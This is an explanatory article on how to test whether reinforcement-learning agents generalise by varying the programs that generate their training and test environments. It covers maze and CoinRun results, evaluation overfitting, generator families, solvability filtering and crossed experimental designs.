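# Testing whether a trained agent generalises by varying the process that generates its environments

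## Agents, generators and the claim to be tested

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for some of what it does, and changes its behaviour to collect more. Researchers mostly train agents in simulation, and many use a second program, the generator, to produce thousands of simulated worlds, such as mazes, platform games or rough ground for walking robots. They then test the trained agent on worlds it has not met. Usually the same generator, with the same settings, produces the test worlds too, so a good score shows only that the agent copes with worlds made that way. Researchers need to vary the generator to find out how the agent would perform under other settings and whether a conclusion about the training method would hold there.

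### An agent in a maze

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2019) describes a small test bed called RandomMazes. An agent has to find a goal in a square maze with sides of 3 to 25 cells. It sees only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around it and moves one cell at a time. It receives a fixed reward if it reaches the goal within 500 steps, and nothing otherwise.

One such maze, with its walls and goal in place, is a *level*, also called an environment, task or context in the literature. An *episode* is one attempt at a level, from the start to the goal or the time limit. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns its observations so far into its next action, or into a probability for each possible action. In a maze larger than the visible patch, a good policy needs memory, so Cobbe and colleagues gave their neural network a component that carries information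 from one step to the next.

The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ slightly below 1 for each step of delay. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, an episode that reaches it in T steps has a return of γ^(T−1). *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of such a maze with γ = 0.99, where an agent that needs 15 to 17 steps gets a return of about 0.85. Without discounting, each episode has a return of 1 or 0, so the average return is the share of mazes that the agent solves.

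A *generator* is a program with fixed settings that produces levels at random. In RandomMazes the settings are the range of sizes and the recipe for the walls, Kruskal's algorithm, which opens passages between neighbouring cells in random order and skips any passage that would close a loop. Every maze therefore has exactly one route between any two points. A random number, the *level seed*, determines which maze comes out. The generator thus defines a probability distribution over levels, and the score of a policy π under a generator g is an average over that distribution:

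J(π, g) = E_{ℓ∼g} [ R(π, ℓ) ]

Here ℓ is a level that g produces and R(π, ℓ) is the expected return of π on that level. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an equivalent definition, using "context" for whatever determines the level. It adds the condition that the context stays the same throughout an episode.

### Four sources of variation

J is an ideal quantity. Measuring it twice would give somewhat different numbers, because chance affects the measurement in four places.

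The narrowest source of variation is the episode. The same agent in the same maze may succeed once and fail the next time, because its policy picks actions at random or because the simulated world is partly random. The next source is the level. A maze 3 cells wide is trivial, unlike one 25 cells wide, so the average depends on which mazes the test included. The third is the *training seed*, the random number that fixes the agent's initial weights and the randomness of its training. Patterson and colleagues compare this to nature and nurture, since two agents trained with the same algorithm start with different weights and then have different experience. Agents that differ only in their seed can perform very differently. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, trained simulated four-legged robots with fourteen curricula, using five agents for each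 combination of curriculum and robot. On one robot, one curriculum had an average success rate of 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 26.4 percentage points across its five agents.

The outermost source is the generator. Had the programmer of RandomMazes allowed loops, or narrowed the range of sizes, every number might have moved.

Older work identifies some of the same sources of variation. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) separates variation across training runs from variation across repeated attempts by one fixed policy. For supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, Dietterich's *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (1998) lists four sources: the choice of test data, the choice of training data, the algorithm's internal randomness, and wrong labels. The distinction between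 training data and internal randomness also matters for generated levels. In their main experiment, Cobbe and colleagues drew a fresh set of training levels for every seed, so the spread between their agents includes variation from the choice of levels. In a later comparison, they removed that source of variation by giving every seed the same 500 levels.

The four sources are nested. A generator can yield many levels and many trained agents, and each agent can attempt each level many times. Averaging over an inner source does not reduce the error from an outer one. The main experiment by Cobbe and colleagues used 10,000 episodes per data point, five training seeds and one generator. Because each episode used a randomly drawn level, 10,000 episodes reduce the chance error from episodes and levels to half a percentage point or less. Five seeds give a rough estimate of how much agents differ,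 but one generator gives no estimate of how much generators differ, however many episodes are run.

### Why researchers began to hold levels out

For a long time, researchers commonly tested agents on the same games they had trained on. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the announcement that accompanied the work on mazes, compares this to testing on the training set in supervised learning. An agent tested this way can score well by memorising what it saw in training. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on a single hand-made level of a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*. It scored 6.97 out of 8 on that level but did worse than a random agent on three of the four other hand-made levels.

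Cobbe and colleagues built a game called CoinRun to measure how much of an agent's score comes from memory. The agent starts at the left of a platform level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. A generator builds each level from a seed, so the supply is practically endless. The team trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more on an unlimited supply, which came to about two million different levels during training. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. The team then switched learning off and tested the agents on *held-out levels*, which came from the same generator but were not used in training. They repeated the procedure with a larger network and, later, in RandomMazes. The table shows the percentage of levels solved, with training levels before the slash and held-out levels after it.

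| Training levels | CoinRun, small network | CoinRun, larger network | RandomMazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 97.7 / 84.8 | 92.1 / 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 92.9 / 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 99.2 / 87.5 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 | 98.8 / 99.4 |

Training scores alone would not have shown that the agent did worse on new mazes. After training on 1,000 mazes, it failed on nearly a third of new ones. With 32,000 training mazes, it still scored more than five points lower on new mazes than on those it had trained on, and the gap closed only somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 training mazes.

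The *generalisation gap* is the difference between the two numbers in each cell, the average score on training levels minus the average score on levels not trained on. It is misleading without the test score, because an agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) extended the experiment to the sixteen generated games of their Procgen benchmark. In some games the gap was small only because the agents did badly on both training and unseen levels. Across the sixteen games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. The team recommended training on 500 levels and testing on the full output of the same generator.

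### What held-out levels leave untested

Testing on held-out levels can show whether an agent has learned something about mazes or has only memorised some of them. But if Kruskal's algorithm built both the training and the held-out mazes, the test cannot show whether the agent has learned about mazes in general or only about mazes built by that algorithm.

Suppose an agent has learned to keep a wall on its right-hand side and walk. In a maze without loops, this rule leads past every open cell, so the agent reaches the goal whenever the time limit allows, and testing it on more held-out mazes from the same generator will not reveal the rule. If the generator is changed to remove a few walls at random, some of the remaining walls become disconnected from the outer wall, and a goal in the middle of the maze may border only on those. An agent that follows the outer wall will then circle it until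 time runs out, even though the task is the same.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that when a generator accepts only a seed, an experimenter can choose only how many levels to train on. It adds that if training already draws on the generator's full range, held-out seeds test for little beyond memorisation. It still recommends testing on held-out seeds as the minimum for all of reinforcement learning, which seems right, since the older practice of testing on the training levels does not even rule out memorisation.

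Justesen and colleagues warned in 2018 that agents trained on generated levels can overfit to the generator's distribution instead of to a particular level, which they called "overfitting on a higher level". In their version of *Frogger*, agents that trained on generated levels of rising difficulty won 57% of new generated levels at the highest difficulty, which the team judged comparable to that of hand-made levels. The agents won none of the five hand-made levels. In *Beyond Specialization* (2026), Jestel, Bach and colleagues trained a navigation agent on maps with scattered obstacles. It reached its goal on 99.5% of new maps of that kind but on only 3.3% of mazes. Agents do not always fail in this way. In *Solarfox*, another game that Justesen and colleagues tried, agents did about as well on hand-made levels as on generated ones. Dependence on the generator therefore has to be measured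 for each agent.

### Two questions about a change of generator

"Does the result generalise?" can mean two different things here, and they call for different experiments.

(a) Does this trained agent work on levels from another generator?

(b) Does a finding about a training method recur when agents are retrained under other generators?

For question (a), the experimenter takes a finished policy π that trained under g, leaves it as it is, and measures J(π, g′) under a new generator g′. No further training takes place. Question (b) concerns the method, the procedure that turns a generator and a seed into a policy. Write A(g, s) for the policy that method A produces under generator g with training seed s. If someone has found that A beats B, the matter to check is whether

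J(A(g, s), g) − J(B(g, s), g),

averaged over seeds, stays positive as g changes. Every new g requires new training runs for both methods.

Dietterich drew this distinction in 1998 with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells needs one good classifier, and it can test the one it intends to ship. A company that sells a mail program that learns what each customer considers junk needs a good learning algorithm, because the program must learn again for every customer. Dietterich also asked whether an algorithm that outperforms others on data from several domains will do so on new ones, and called this "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning". Patterson and colleagues compare an agent to one rat in a maze and an algorithm with all its settings fixed to a subspecies of rat, so judging the algorithm requires testing more than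 one agent.

There is good evidence that findings about methods in one environment can fail to recur in another. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, trained agents in the two most widely used versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. They state that they are testing whether the same algorithm can produce a good policy in both versions, not whether a policy transfers between them. Over 30 seeds, two algorithms that learn a model of their environment matched or beat a popular algorithm without such a model in one version, but earned no reward in the other. The two versions differ substantially. One has an extra joint, a different form of reward, and episodes that do not end when the robot falls over. The experiment therefore shows that a ranking of algorithms can fail to hold between tasks that share a name and a purpose, but it gives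 little evidence about how often smaller changes would have the same effect.

Rankings of algorithms also depend on which tasks a benchmark includes. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, compared two well-known algorithms on different subsets of Atari games and found that their order depends on the subset. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) quantifies the effect for robot-control tasks. The winner on a random subset of 10 datasets differs from the winner on the full benchmark of 57 about 25% of the time. The figure falls to about 15% for subsets of 20 and about 10% for subsets of 25. A game or a dataset is a coarser unit than a generator setting, but a ranking from one or two generator settings is likewise weak evidence about the rest.

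The answers to (a) and (b) can differ in either direction. The agent of Jestel and colleagues that failed on mazes is a clear "no" to (a), yet the same training method, run afresh on mazes, produced agents that solved 75.1% of them. Conversely, an agent might carry over perfectly to a new generator even though its training method no longer beats the rival method there.

Some experiments combine the two. Gilewicz and colleagues trained their robots on random terrain, then scored every agent on seven families of terrain that no method had trained on, such as stairs and trenches. For each agent, the scores answer question (a). But they also used the scores to rank training methods, and on three of the five robots the best method on random terrain was not the best on the held-out families. On one robot, a method that trains only on easy terrain scored almost the same on random terrain as a method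 that adjusts the difficulty to the robot's success (61.6% and 62.3%), but on held-out terrain they scored 38.6% and 45.8%. This is a finding about how well a method's agents transfer. Testing question (b) for this finding would require changing the terrain generator used for training and repeating the comparison.

### Environment overfitting and uncertainty overfitting

The most careful account of what varying the environment protects against predates CoinRun. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues described evaluation as a game between a designer, who builds a learning algorithm, and an evaluator, who scores it. They assumed that the designer wants only the best score. Real designers are seldom that selfish, and their bias is mostly unintentional, but a method that holds up against a selfish designer also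 means that an honest one doesn't have to guard against unintentional bias.

The *target distribution* is the range of conditions in which an algorithm is supposed to work. *Evaluation overfitting* is doing well in the evaluation but not in the target distribution. One form is *data overfitting*, in which a learned function fits the particular data it saw but fails on fresh data from the same environment. Another is *environment overfitting*, in which the learning algorithm is too closely tailored to the test environment. An extreme example comes from Mountain Car, a classic exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The best policy has long been known, so an entry that plays it from the first step, without learning anything, would beat every algorithm that actually learns. Environment overfitting also occurs, in a milder form, whenever a designer tries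 out learning rates on a simulator until the score is good.

Tailoring an algorithm is not a fault in itself. Whiteson and colleagues call it *fitting* when a designer adapts the algorithm to the target distribution and sacrifices performance outside it, and *overfitting* when the designer adapts it to the evaluation and sacrifices performance on the target. The wall-following agent is fitted if the building it will work in has no loops, but overfitted if the building may have loops and only the test mazes lack them. The agent is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from any score which it is until someone has said what the agent is for.

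Their remedy is to score algorithms on many environments drawn at random. A *generalised environment* is a pair G = ⟨Θ, μ⟩, where Θ is a set of environments and μ is a probability distribution over it. One of their examples is a helicopter that must hover in an unknown wind. Each wind gives one environment, and μ sets how likely each wind is. In the terms used for mazes, each θ in Θ is a level and G is a generator. Their algorithms are scored while they are still learning, whereas the agents in CoinRun have finished learning before the test.

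They propose three ways of using this.

In the *open* methodology, everybody knows G. The designer may draw any number of environments from it for tuning, and the evaluator then draws new ones for the test. This protects against data overfitting and environment overfitting, since nobody can tune for an environment that does not exist yet. It also takes few resources and lets researchers compare algorithms years apart. The recommended Procgen test, with its public generators and fresh test levels, is similar. The open methodology still allows *uncertainty overfitting*. If G only approximates the target distribution, a designer can exploit features of G that the target lacks. In a forerunner of this work, *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009) conceded that an algorithm customised to a generalised version of Mountain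 Car may fail on other generalised tasks.

In the *secret* methodology, the designer receives a fixed handful of environments for tuning and never sees G. The evaluator tests on other environments from G. An algorithm that relies on peculiarities of the tuning environments will do badly, so the methodology also protects against uncertainty overfitting. Nobody needs to write G down as long as someone can supply sample environments. However, a trusted third party must keep G secret. That works for a competition but hardly for a benchmark that researchers use for years, because G must stay hidden the whole time.

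The *meta-generalised* methodology removes the need for secrecy by drawing the generalised environment at random. It uses a pair H = ⟨Γ, τ⟩, where Γ is a set of generalised environments and τ is a distribution over them. The evaluator draws one G from Γ and keeps it fixed for a whole series of environments, called a *meta-trial*, then draws another G for the next series. Variation within Γ represents the evaluator's uncertainty about the true target, and a designer who knows H still cannot know which G will be drawn. When the environments are generated levels, Γ and τ form a *generator family*, which is a set of generators with a rule for drawing from it. The method needs many trials, and Whiteson and colleagues thought the number prohibitive in many settings. An algorithm can still overfit to H if the family represents the target poorly, though ideally this is less severe than overfitting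 to a single generalised environment.

In a meta-trial, the experimenter draws a generator, trains agents on its levels, scores them on further levels from it, and repeats the process with the next generator. This is roughly the experiment needed to answer question (b). To answer question (a), the experimenter would have to train agents under one generator and test them under another.

### Why a family of generators is not one large generator

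Each generator is a distribution over levels, so a distribution over generators seems to amount to a single distribution over levels. It might therefore be simpler to mix all the generators together, draw levels from the mixture, and use the ordinary held-out test.

For a single level the shortcut is sound. The probability of drawing level ℓ is

P(ℓ) = Σ_g τ(g) P(ℓ | g),

whichever way one describes the draw. For a series of n levels from one generator it fails. Their joint probability is

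P(ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ) = Σ_g τ(g) P(ℓ₁ | g) ⋯ P(ℓₙ | g),

and this is not the product P(ℓ₁) ⋯ P(ℓₙ) that independent draws from the mixture would have. The levels of one series have a generator in common. Whiteson and colleagues give this as the reason why τ cannot be "flattened".

For example, a family might contain two equally likely generators, one that builds mazes without loops and one that builds mazes with loops. A hundred draws from the mixture would contain about fifty mazes of each kind, while a hundred levels from one meta-trial would all be of the same kind.

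This changes what the agents learn. An agent trained on the mixture meets loops from the start, which discourages wall-following, while an agent trained under the loop-free generator never meets one. Training on the mixture is a third training condition, and its result need not lie between the results of the other two. If method A beats method B without loops and loses to it with loops, a comparison on the mixture will show only which method does better on the mixture and will hide the reversal.

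It also affects what we can conclude from a score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trained agent solves every maze without loops and 40% of mazes with them. Its average over the family is 70%, and a test on 1,000 mixed mazes would correctly report about 70%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. But anyone who uses the agent in a single building will see either 100% or 40%, and a researcher who had drawn only one generator would have precisely measured one of those figures, 30 points away from the family's average. The standard error covers only the chance variation in which mazes are drawn from the two known generators. If those two are themselves a sample from a larger family, conclusions about that family are limited by a sample of two generators, however many mazes are tested.

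The experimenter therefore has to record which generator produced each level, and the number of generators needed depends on the claim. In the table, a *held-out generator* is one that produced no training levels and that nobody used for tuning.

| Claim | Least test that supports it |
|---|---|
| This agent can solve the levels it trained on | Repeated episodes on those levels |
| This agent works on new levels from its generator | Held-out levels from the training generator |
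| This agent works under one particular other generator | Levels from that generator, which must be held out |
| This agent works across a family of generators | Levels from several held-out generators, drawn by the family's rule, with a score for each |
| Method A beats method B under this generator | Several training seeds for each method, scored on held-out levels |
| Method A beats method B across a family of generators | Both methods retrained under several generators from the family, with several seeds under each, scored on held-out levels of each |
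| Agents from method A transfer to new generators better than agents from method B | Both methods retrained under several training generators, with several seeds under each, scored on several held-out generators |

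## Building the family of generators

A test across generators starts with a written description of what will vary. For mazes, this might be "sides of 5 to 25 cells, one of three construction algorithms, up to 10% of the leftover walls removed, goal in any open cell". Anything the description omits stays constant, so the test can't support conclusions about it. Some constants are easy to overlook. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) examines two maze-solving networks trained only on mazes whose start was at a dead end. A network could come to depend on that, yet a list of sizes and algorithms would not include it.

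### Numerical settings

The easiest things to vary are numbers the generator already uses: the size of the world, the density of obstacles, the chance that an action fails, the area where the goal may appear and, if the generator mixes several kinds of level, the share of each kind.

A numeric parameter such as corridor width can vary between levels or between generators. Jestel and colleagues drew a new corridor width for every maze, so an agent trained on their mazes encountered the whole range of widths. To test how agents trained in wide corridors cope with narrow ones, they would have needed one generator with wide corridors and another with narrow ones, with separate agents trained on each.

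A small change in a numeric parameter can also change the structure of the levels. *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a maze library that offers *percolation*, which opens each wall independently with probability p. An n × n grid has 2n(n − 1) pairs of neighbouring cells, and a loop-free maze connects n² − 1 of them, which leaves (n − 1)² walls. Each wall opened adds one independent loop, so percolation adds p(n − 1)² loops on average, or about eight in a 10 × 10 maze with p = 0.1. A few loops can defeat a wall-following agent, so most of the interesting values of p are close to zero, and evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 would miss most of them.

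### Different algorithms for the same task

Changing a generator's numerical settings cannot turn a maze into an open field with scattered obstacles. To get differences of that kind, Jestel and colleagues wrote four generators for one task, in which a wheeled robot has to reach a goal without hitting anything.

| Generator | How it builds a map | How it keeps the goal within reach |
|---|---|---|
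| Sparse | Places obstacles of random size and shape at random positions | Leaves a minimum gap between obstacles |
| Maze (Prim's algorithm) | Grows a loop-free maze from one cell by repeatedly opening a random wall to a new cell, then removes a share of the other walls | Connects every cell to the maze |
| Graph | Scatters points, links neighbouring ones, deletes some links and widens the rest into corridors | Never deletes a link of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all points |
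| Wave Function Collapse | Fills a grid with tiles so that each tile fits its neighbours under fixed rules | Uses only the largest connected free area |

Generators can also differ in subtler structural ways. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) trains models only on mazes from Wilson's algorithm and tests them on mazes from other algorithms, some of which have loops. Wilson's algorithm builds a maze from random walks and erases any loops they make, so every loop-free maze is equally likely. Randomised depth-first search digs a passage until it gets stuck and then backtracks. According to *Beyond Semantics* (2025), this method produces long corridors with few branches, while Kruskal's algorithm tends to produce short connections and dead ends.

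Numerical variation lets an experimenter plot the agent's score against the setting and see where it starts to fall. Structural variation can show that the agent depends on something the programmer never made adjustable. A good family has both, with a few algorithms and several numerical settings for each. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends a similar compromise for new environments, where a program randomises the detail and the researcher controls the factors under study.

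### Choosing the ranges

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set an early pattern for numerical settings. They took six simulated control tasks and made three versions of each. Version D (deterministic) keeps every physical setting at its default. Version R (random) draws each setting uniformly from an interval around the default. Version E (extreme) draws each setting from two outer intervals, one on either side of the interval in R. These are the ranges for three of the tasks, a pendulum and two simulated robots:

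| Task | Setting | D | R | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Length and mass (each) | 1 | 0.75–1.25 | 0.5–0.75 or 1.25–1.5 |
| HalfCheetah | Power | 0.90 | 0.70–1.10 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.10–1.30 |
| Hopper | Power | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.40–0.60 or 0.90–1.10 |
| Both robots | Torso density | 1000 | 750–1250 | 500–750 or 1250–1500 |
| Both robots | Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

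They trained agents on each version and tested them on all three. Their interpolation score is the success rate of agents trained and tested on R. Their extrapolation score combines the results of training on D and testing on R, training on D and testing on E, and training on R and testing on E. Agents using PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, with a simple network had an average success rate over the six tasks of 78% when trained and tested on D, 71% for interpolation and 48% for extrapolation.

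The size of that drop is partly due to the design, because Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on D would struggle in R and fail in E. This is reasonable for a benchmark meant to separate good methods from bad ones, but it means the drop isn't evidence of how fragile agents are in general. It is better to base the ranges on measurements of the conditions in which the agent will work, such as the corridor widths in the buildings where a robot will drive. If there is no target environment yet, physical limits can at least rule out absurd values.

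The distribution within a range also matters. In CartPole, another of the six tasks, the agent balances a pole whose default mass is 0.1. R draws the mass uniformly from 0.05 to 0.5, so eight draws in nine give a pole heavier than the default. When a range spans a factor of ten, drawing the logarithm uniformly often better matches what the experimenter intends.

### Interpolation, extrapolation and combinations

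Because E draws every setting from its outer intervals, all the settings are extreme at once. For HalfCheetah, R covers half of the full range of each of three settings, so it contains an eighth of all combinations by volume. E contains another eighth. The remaining three quarters mix ordinary and extreme settings and appear in neither version. If an agent trained on R fails in E, we can't tell from this test whether extreme friction alone would have caused the failure.

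A train/test split can separate these cases. In the survey's example, training varies either friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, or gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1. A test with friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is interpolation. A test with both at 0.5 is *combinatorial interpolation*, since the agent has met each value but never the two together. A test with friction 0.2 is extrapolation. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a test can also extrapolate in one setting while interpolating in another. Such a test shows which setting the agent has trouble with.

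The choice of algorithm is categorical, with nothing halfway between Prim's algorithm and Wave Function Collapse, so a test on an algorithm the agent never saw in training is always extrapolation. The survey ranks extrapolation to new categories as the hardest kind, above extrapolation along a numerical scale.

When settings are numerical, researchers can measure how far the test lies from training. In *The Sandbox Environment for Generalizable Agent Research (SEGAR)*, Hjelm, Mazoure and colleagues (2022) wrote every setting of a simulated world as an explicit probability distribution. They computed the Wasserstein distance between training and test worlds, which is roughly the least total movement that turns one set of values into the other. Larger distances went with larger generalisation gaps for PPO agents, but the relationship was weak in worlds with obstacles or special surfaces. The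 distance also compares only how worlds start out, so it doesn't capture differences in the rules they follow.

### Drawing settings independently or jointly

The default is to draw each setting independently at random, which covers combinations that nobody would have thought of. Random draws are also the only practical way to cover a very large number of combinations. In *Environment Probing Interaction Policies* (2019), eight settings of the Hopper robot take five values each, which makes 5⁸ = 390,625 environments.

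Joint draws make more sense when settings depend on each other in the world that the family represents (heavier robots usually have stronger motors) or when many combinations are impossible. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert et al., 2025) generates both a level and an instruction such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". Drawing the two independently makes most pairs unsolvable, often because the level lacks an object that the instruction mentions. Drawing the level first and restricting the instruction to its objects makes solvable pairs more likely. However, if two settings always vary together in joint draws, the results can't separate their effects.

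### Whether one policy can be best everywhere

In *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Irpan and Song (2019) propose that a single policy should be optimal in every training and test environment in a family. Varying the wall textures meets this condition because the best action stays the same.

Hidden physics can prevent a policy without memory from acting well in every environment. Suppose a family varies gravity, and a hopping robot observes only the current positions and velocities of its joints. The same observation can occur under weak and strong gravity, but the best push differs. A policy without memory must push equally hard in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. Its low score would then reflect missing information, not a failure to learn. Many of the agents that Packer and colleagues tested had this problem, because masses and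 forces varied while the policy received only the current state.

A designer can repair the family by adding the hidden setting to the observation, or by giving the policy a memory so that it can work out the gravity after a few steps. Neither repair is certain to help. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context* recounts earlier experiments in which agents did not always benefit from direct access to the settings. In experiments by Packer and colleagues, PPO with a recurrent network, which has memory, succeeded in only 27% of episodes even on the default version.

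Taken literally, the principle also rules out many ordinary mazes. An agent that sees only the cells around it can't know which way to turn at the first fork, so no policy takes the shortest route in every maze. It seems more useful to require only that the best policy possible with the agent's observations does well under every generator in the family. If it can't, the experimenter should either reveal more to the agent or state that the test measures a compromise. Irpan and Song accept that a compromise may be enough when the aim is one robust policy.

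### Solvable levels

An impossible level gives every agent a score of zero. If one generator produces more impossible levels than another, the difference in scores looks like a failure to generalise. Impossible levels can be common. *Procedural Content Generation using Neuroevolution and Novelty Search* (2022) reports that only 0.2% of purely random mazes and 8% of random levels for a *Super Mario* game were solvable.

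The safest approach is to build levels so that they must be solvable, as all four generators of Jestel and colleagues do. Otherwise, a program can check each finished level. For grid mazes, *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) uses breadth-first search, which marks the cells one step from the start, then those two steps away, and so on until it finds no new cells. The maze is solvable if the goal is among the marked cells. The search also gives the length of the shortest route, which the experimenter should compare with the time limit. Other options listed in *Active Learning for Classifying 2D Grid-Based Level Completability* (2023) are programs that repair broken levels and generators that produce an example solution with each level.

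Richer tasks are harder to check for solvability. A level may contain the right key, but behind the door it opens, and Furelos-Blanco and colleagues note that guaranteeing solvability may require solving the problem during generation. In one of the few detailed reports of such a check, people played all 1,000 evaluation levels of *Avalon* (2022), a benchmark of generated worlds. The team replaced ten levels, four because of bugs and six because no player had solved them. Only one of the ten was impossible, so the check apparently also removed a few levels that were just very hard.

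Discarding unsolvable levels changes the generator. If a share s(g) of the levels from generator g is solvable, each solvable level ends up with probability

P(ℓ | g, solvable) = P(ℓ | g) / s(g),

and all others with probability zero. This can shift the settings that the experimenter meant to control. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes a generator for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes to storage places. It places between 1 and 10 boxes, and one unreachable box makes the whole level impossible. Suppose each box were reachable with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A level with one box would pass the check 80% of the time and a level with ten boxes only 11% of the time. If the generator drew the number of boxes uniformly, the average would fall from 5.5 before the check to 3.8 after it, although the description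 of the family still said "1 to 10 boxes".

To prevent this, the experimenter can draw the settings first and then redraw only the level seed until the level is solvable. This keeps the intended distribution of the number of boxes, though the arrangements for each number may still be easier than before filtering. A low s(g), or a histogram of settings that changes after the solvability check, is a sign that filtering has altered the family.

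Smarter construction can have the same side effect. For the solitaire puzzle BoxOff, *Improving Solvability for Procedurally Generated Challenges in Physical Solitaire Games* (2018) reports that a new set-up rule raised the share of solvable puzzles from 27% to 88% but also produced more easy ones.

### The sampling procedure

Once the family is specified, the test is a set of nested loops, with K generators, S agents per method and generator, and L test levels per generator.

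```
 1  for k = 1 to K:
 2      draw the settings of generator g[k] by the family's rule
 3      log the settings, the random seed of the draw and the code version
 4      reserve L level seeds for testing and build those levels
 5      log the share of levels that failed the solvability check
 6  for k = 1 to K:
 7      for each method m:
 8          for s = 1 to S:
 9              train agent[m,k,s] with method m and training seed s
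10                  on levels from g[k], leaving out the reserved seeds
11  for each agent[m,k,s]:
12      switch learning off
13      for j = 1 to K:
14          score[m,k,s,j] = average score on the reserved levels of g[j]
```

The scores with j = k show how a change of generator affects the results of a training method, and the scores with j ≠ k show how it affects the performance of a finished agent.

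The log should contain enough information for someone else to rebuild every level. A level's seed is not enough, because an update to the generator can make the same seed produce a different maze. Ivanitskiy and colleagues store the generator's settings in the same file as the mazes. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator of research tasks for AI agents. A file of about a dozen lines fully specifies each task, including which datasets the agent may use and which it never sees.

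### Nested and crossed designs

The procedure above is *crossed*, since every method trains under every generator. In a *nested* design, each group of agents has its own generators. For example, method A might train under generators 1 to 5 and method B under generators 6 to 10.

Nesting makes comparisons between methods much less precise. Suppose the score of method m under generator g with seed s is

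Y = μ_m + a_g + b_mg + e_mgs,

where μ_m is the method's average over the family, a_g is how easy the generator is for all methods, b_mg is how well it suits this method in particular, and e_mgs is the luck of the seed. Treat the last three as independent, with variances σ_a², σ_b² and σ_e². If each method trains S agents under each of K generators, the variance of the estimated difference between two methods is

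crossed: 2σ_b²/K + 2σ_e²/(KS)

nested: 2(σ_a² + σ_b²)/K + 2σ_e²/(KS)

In the crossed design, both methods face the same generators, so each generator's easiness cancels out of the comparison. With invented standard deviations of 20 points for easiness, 5 for suitability and 10 for seeds, and with five generators and five seeds, the standard error is 4.2 points for the crossed design and 13.3 for the nested one. Each design needs 50 training runs.

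Some nesting is unavoidable. Each agent is trained on one generator (or one mixture), so agents are nested within training generators even when methods are crossed with them. Line 8 therefore trains several agents per generator, because with only one, an unlucky seed would look the same as a hard generator. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025), which predicts how well an agent will generalise from its weights, trains 3,000 CoinRun agents on 20 levels each and tests them on 500 others. If the 20 levels differ from agent to agent, they add to the spread in scores, as in the main CoinRun experiment. This is harmless when the aim is to produce a wide range of agents, but it is a problem when the aim is to find out where the spread comes from.

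Testing every agent on every test generator is relatively easy, because testing takes little compute compared with training. Packer and colleagues did this with all three versions, and Jestel and colleagues did it with all four map generators.

### Families that vary the wrong thing

Appearance is easy to vary, and some benchmarks vary little else. *VIGOR* (2026) tests agents on one suite of control tasks under seven types of visual distraction at two levels of difficulty. On a second suite, with robot arms, the performance of most rival methods fell to near zero under the harder distractions, so such a test can be hard to pass. But it shows only whether an agent can ignore the distraction, because the underlying task stays the same. One can check a family of generators for this limitation by running a scripted solver that reads the true state of the world instead of the image. If the solver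 takes the same actions under every generator, the family varies only appearance.

Difficulty can also vary along with structure. *Chain-of-Sketch* (2024) notes that maze algorithms differ in the average length of their paths and in how often the paths branch. An agent that scores worse on depth-first mazes than on Kruskal mazes may struggle with long corridors, or it may run out of time on longer routes. Comparing only mazes whose shortest routes are similar in length helps separate these explanations. If the difference in scores disappears, length was probably the cause. The library of Ivanitskiy and colleagues can filter mazes by path length, but any such filter should be logged because it changes the distribution.

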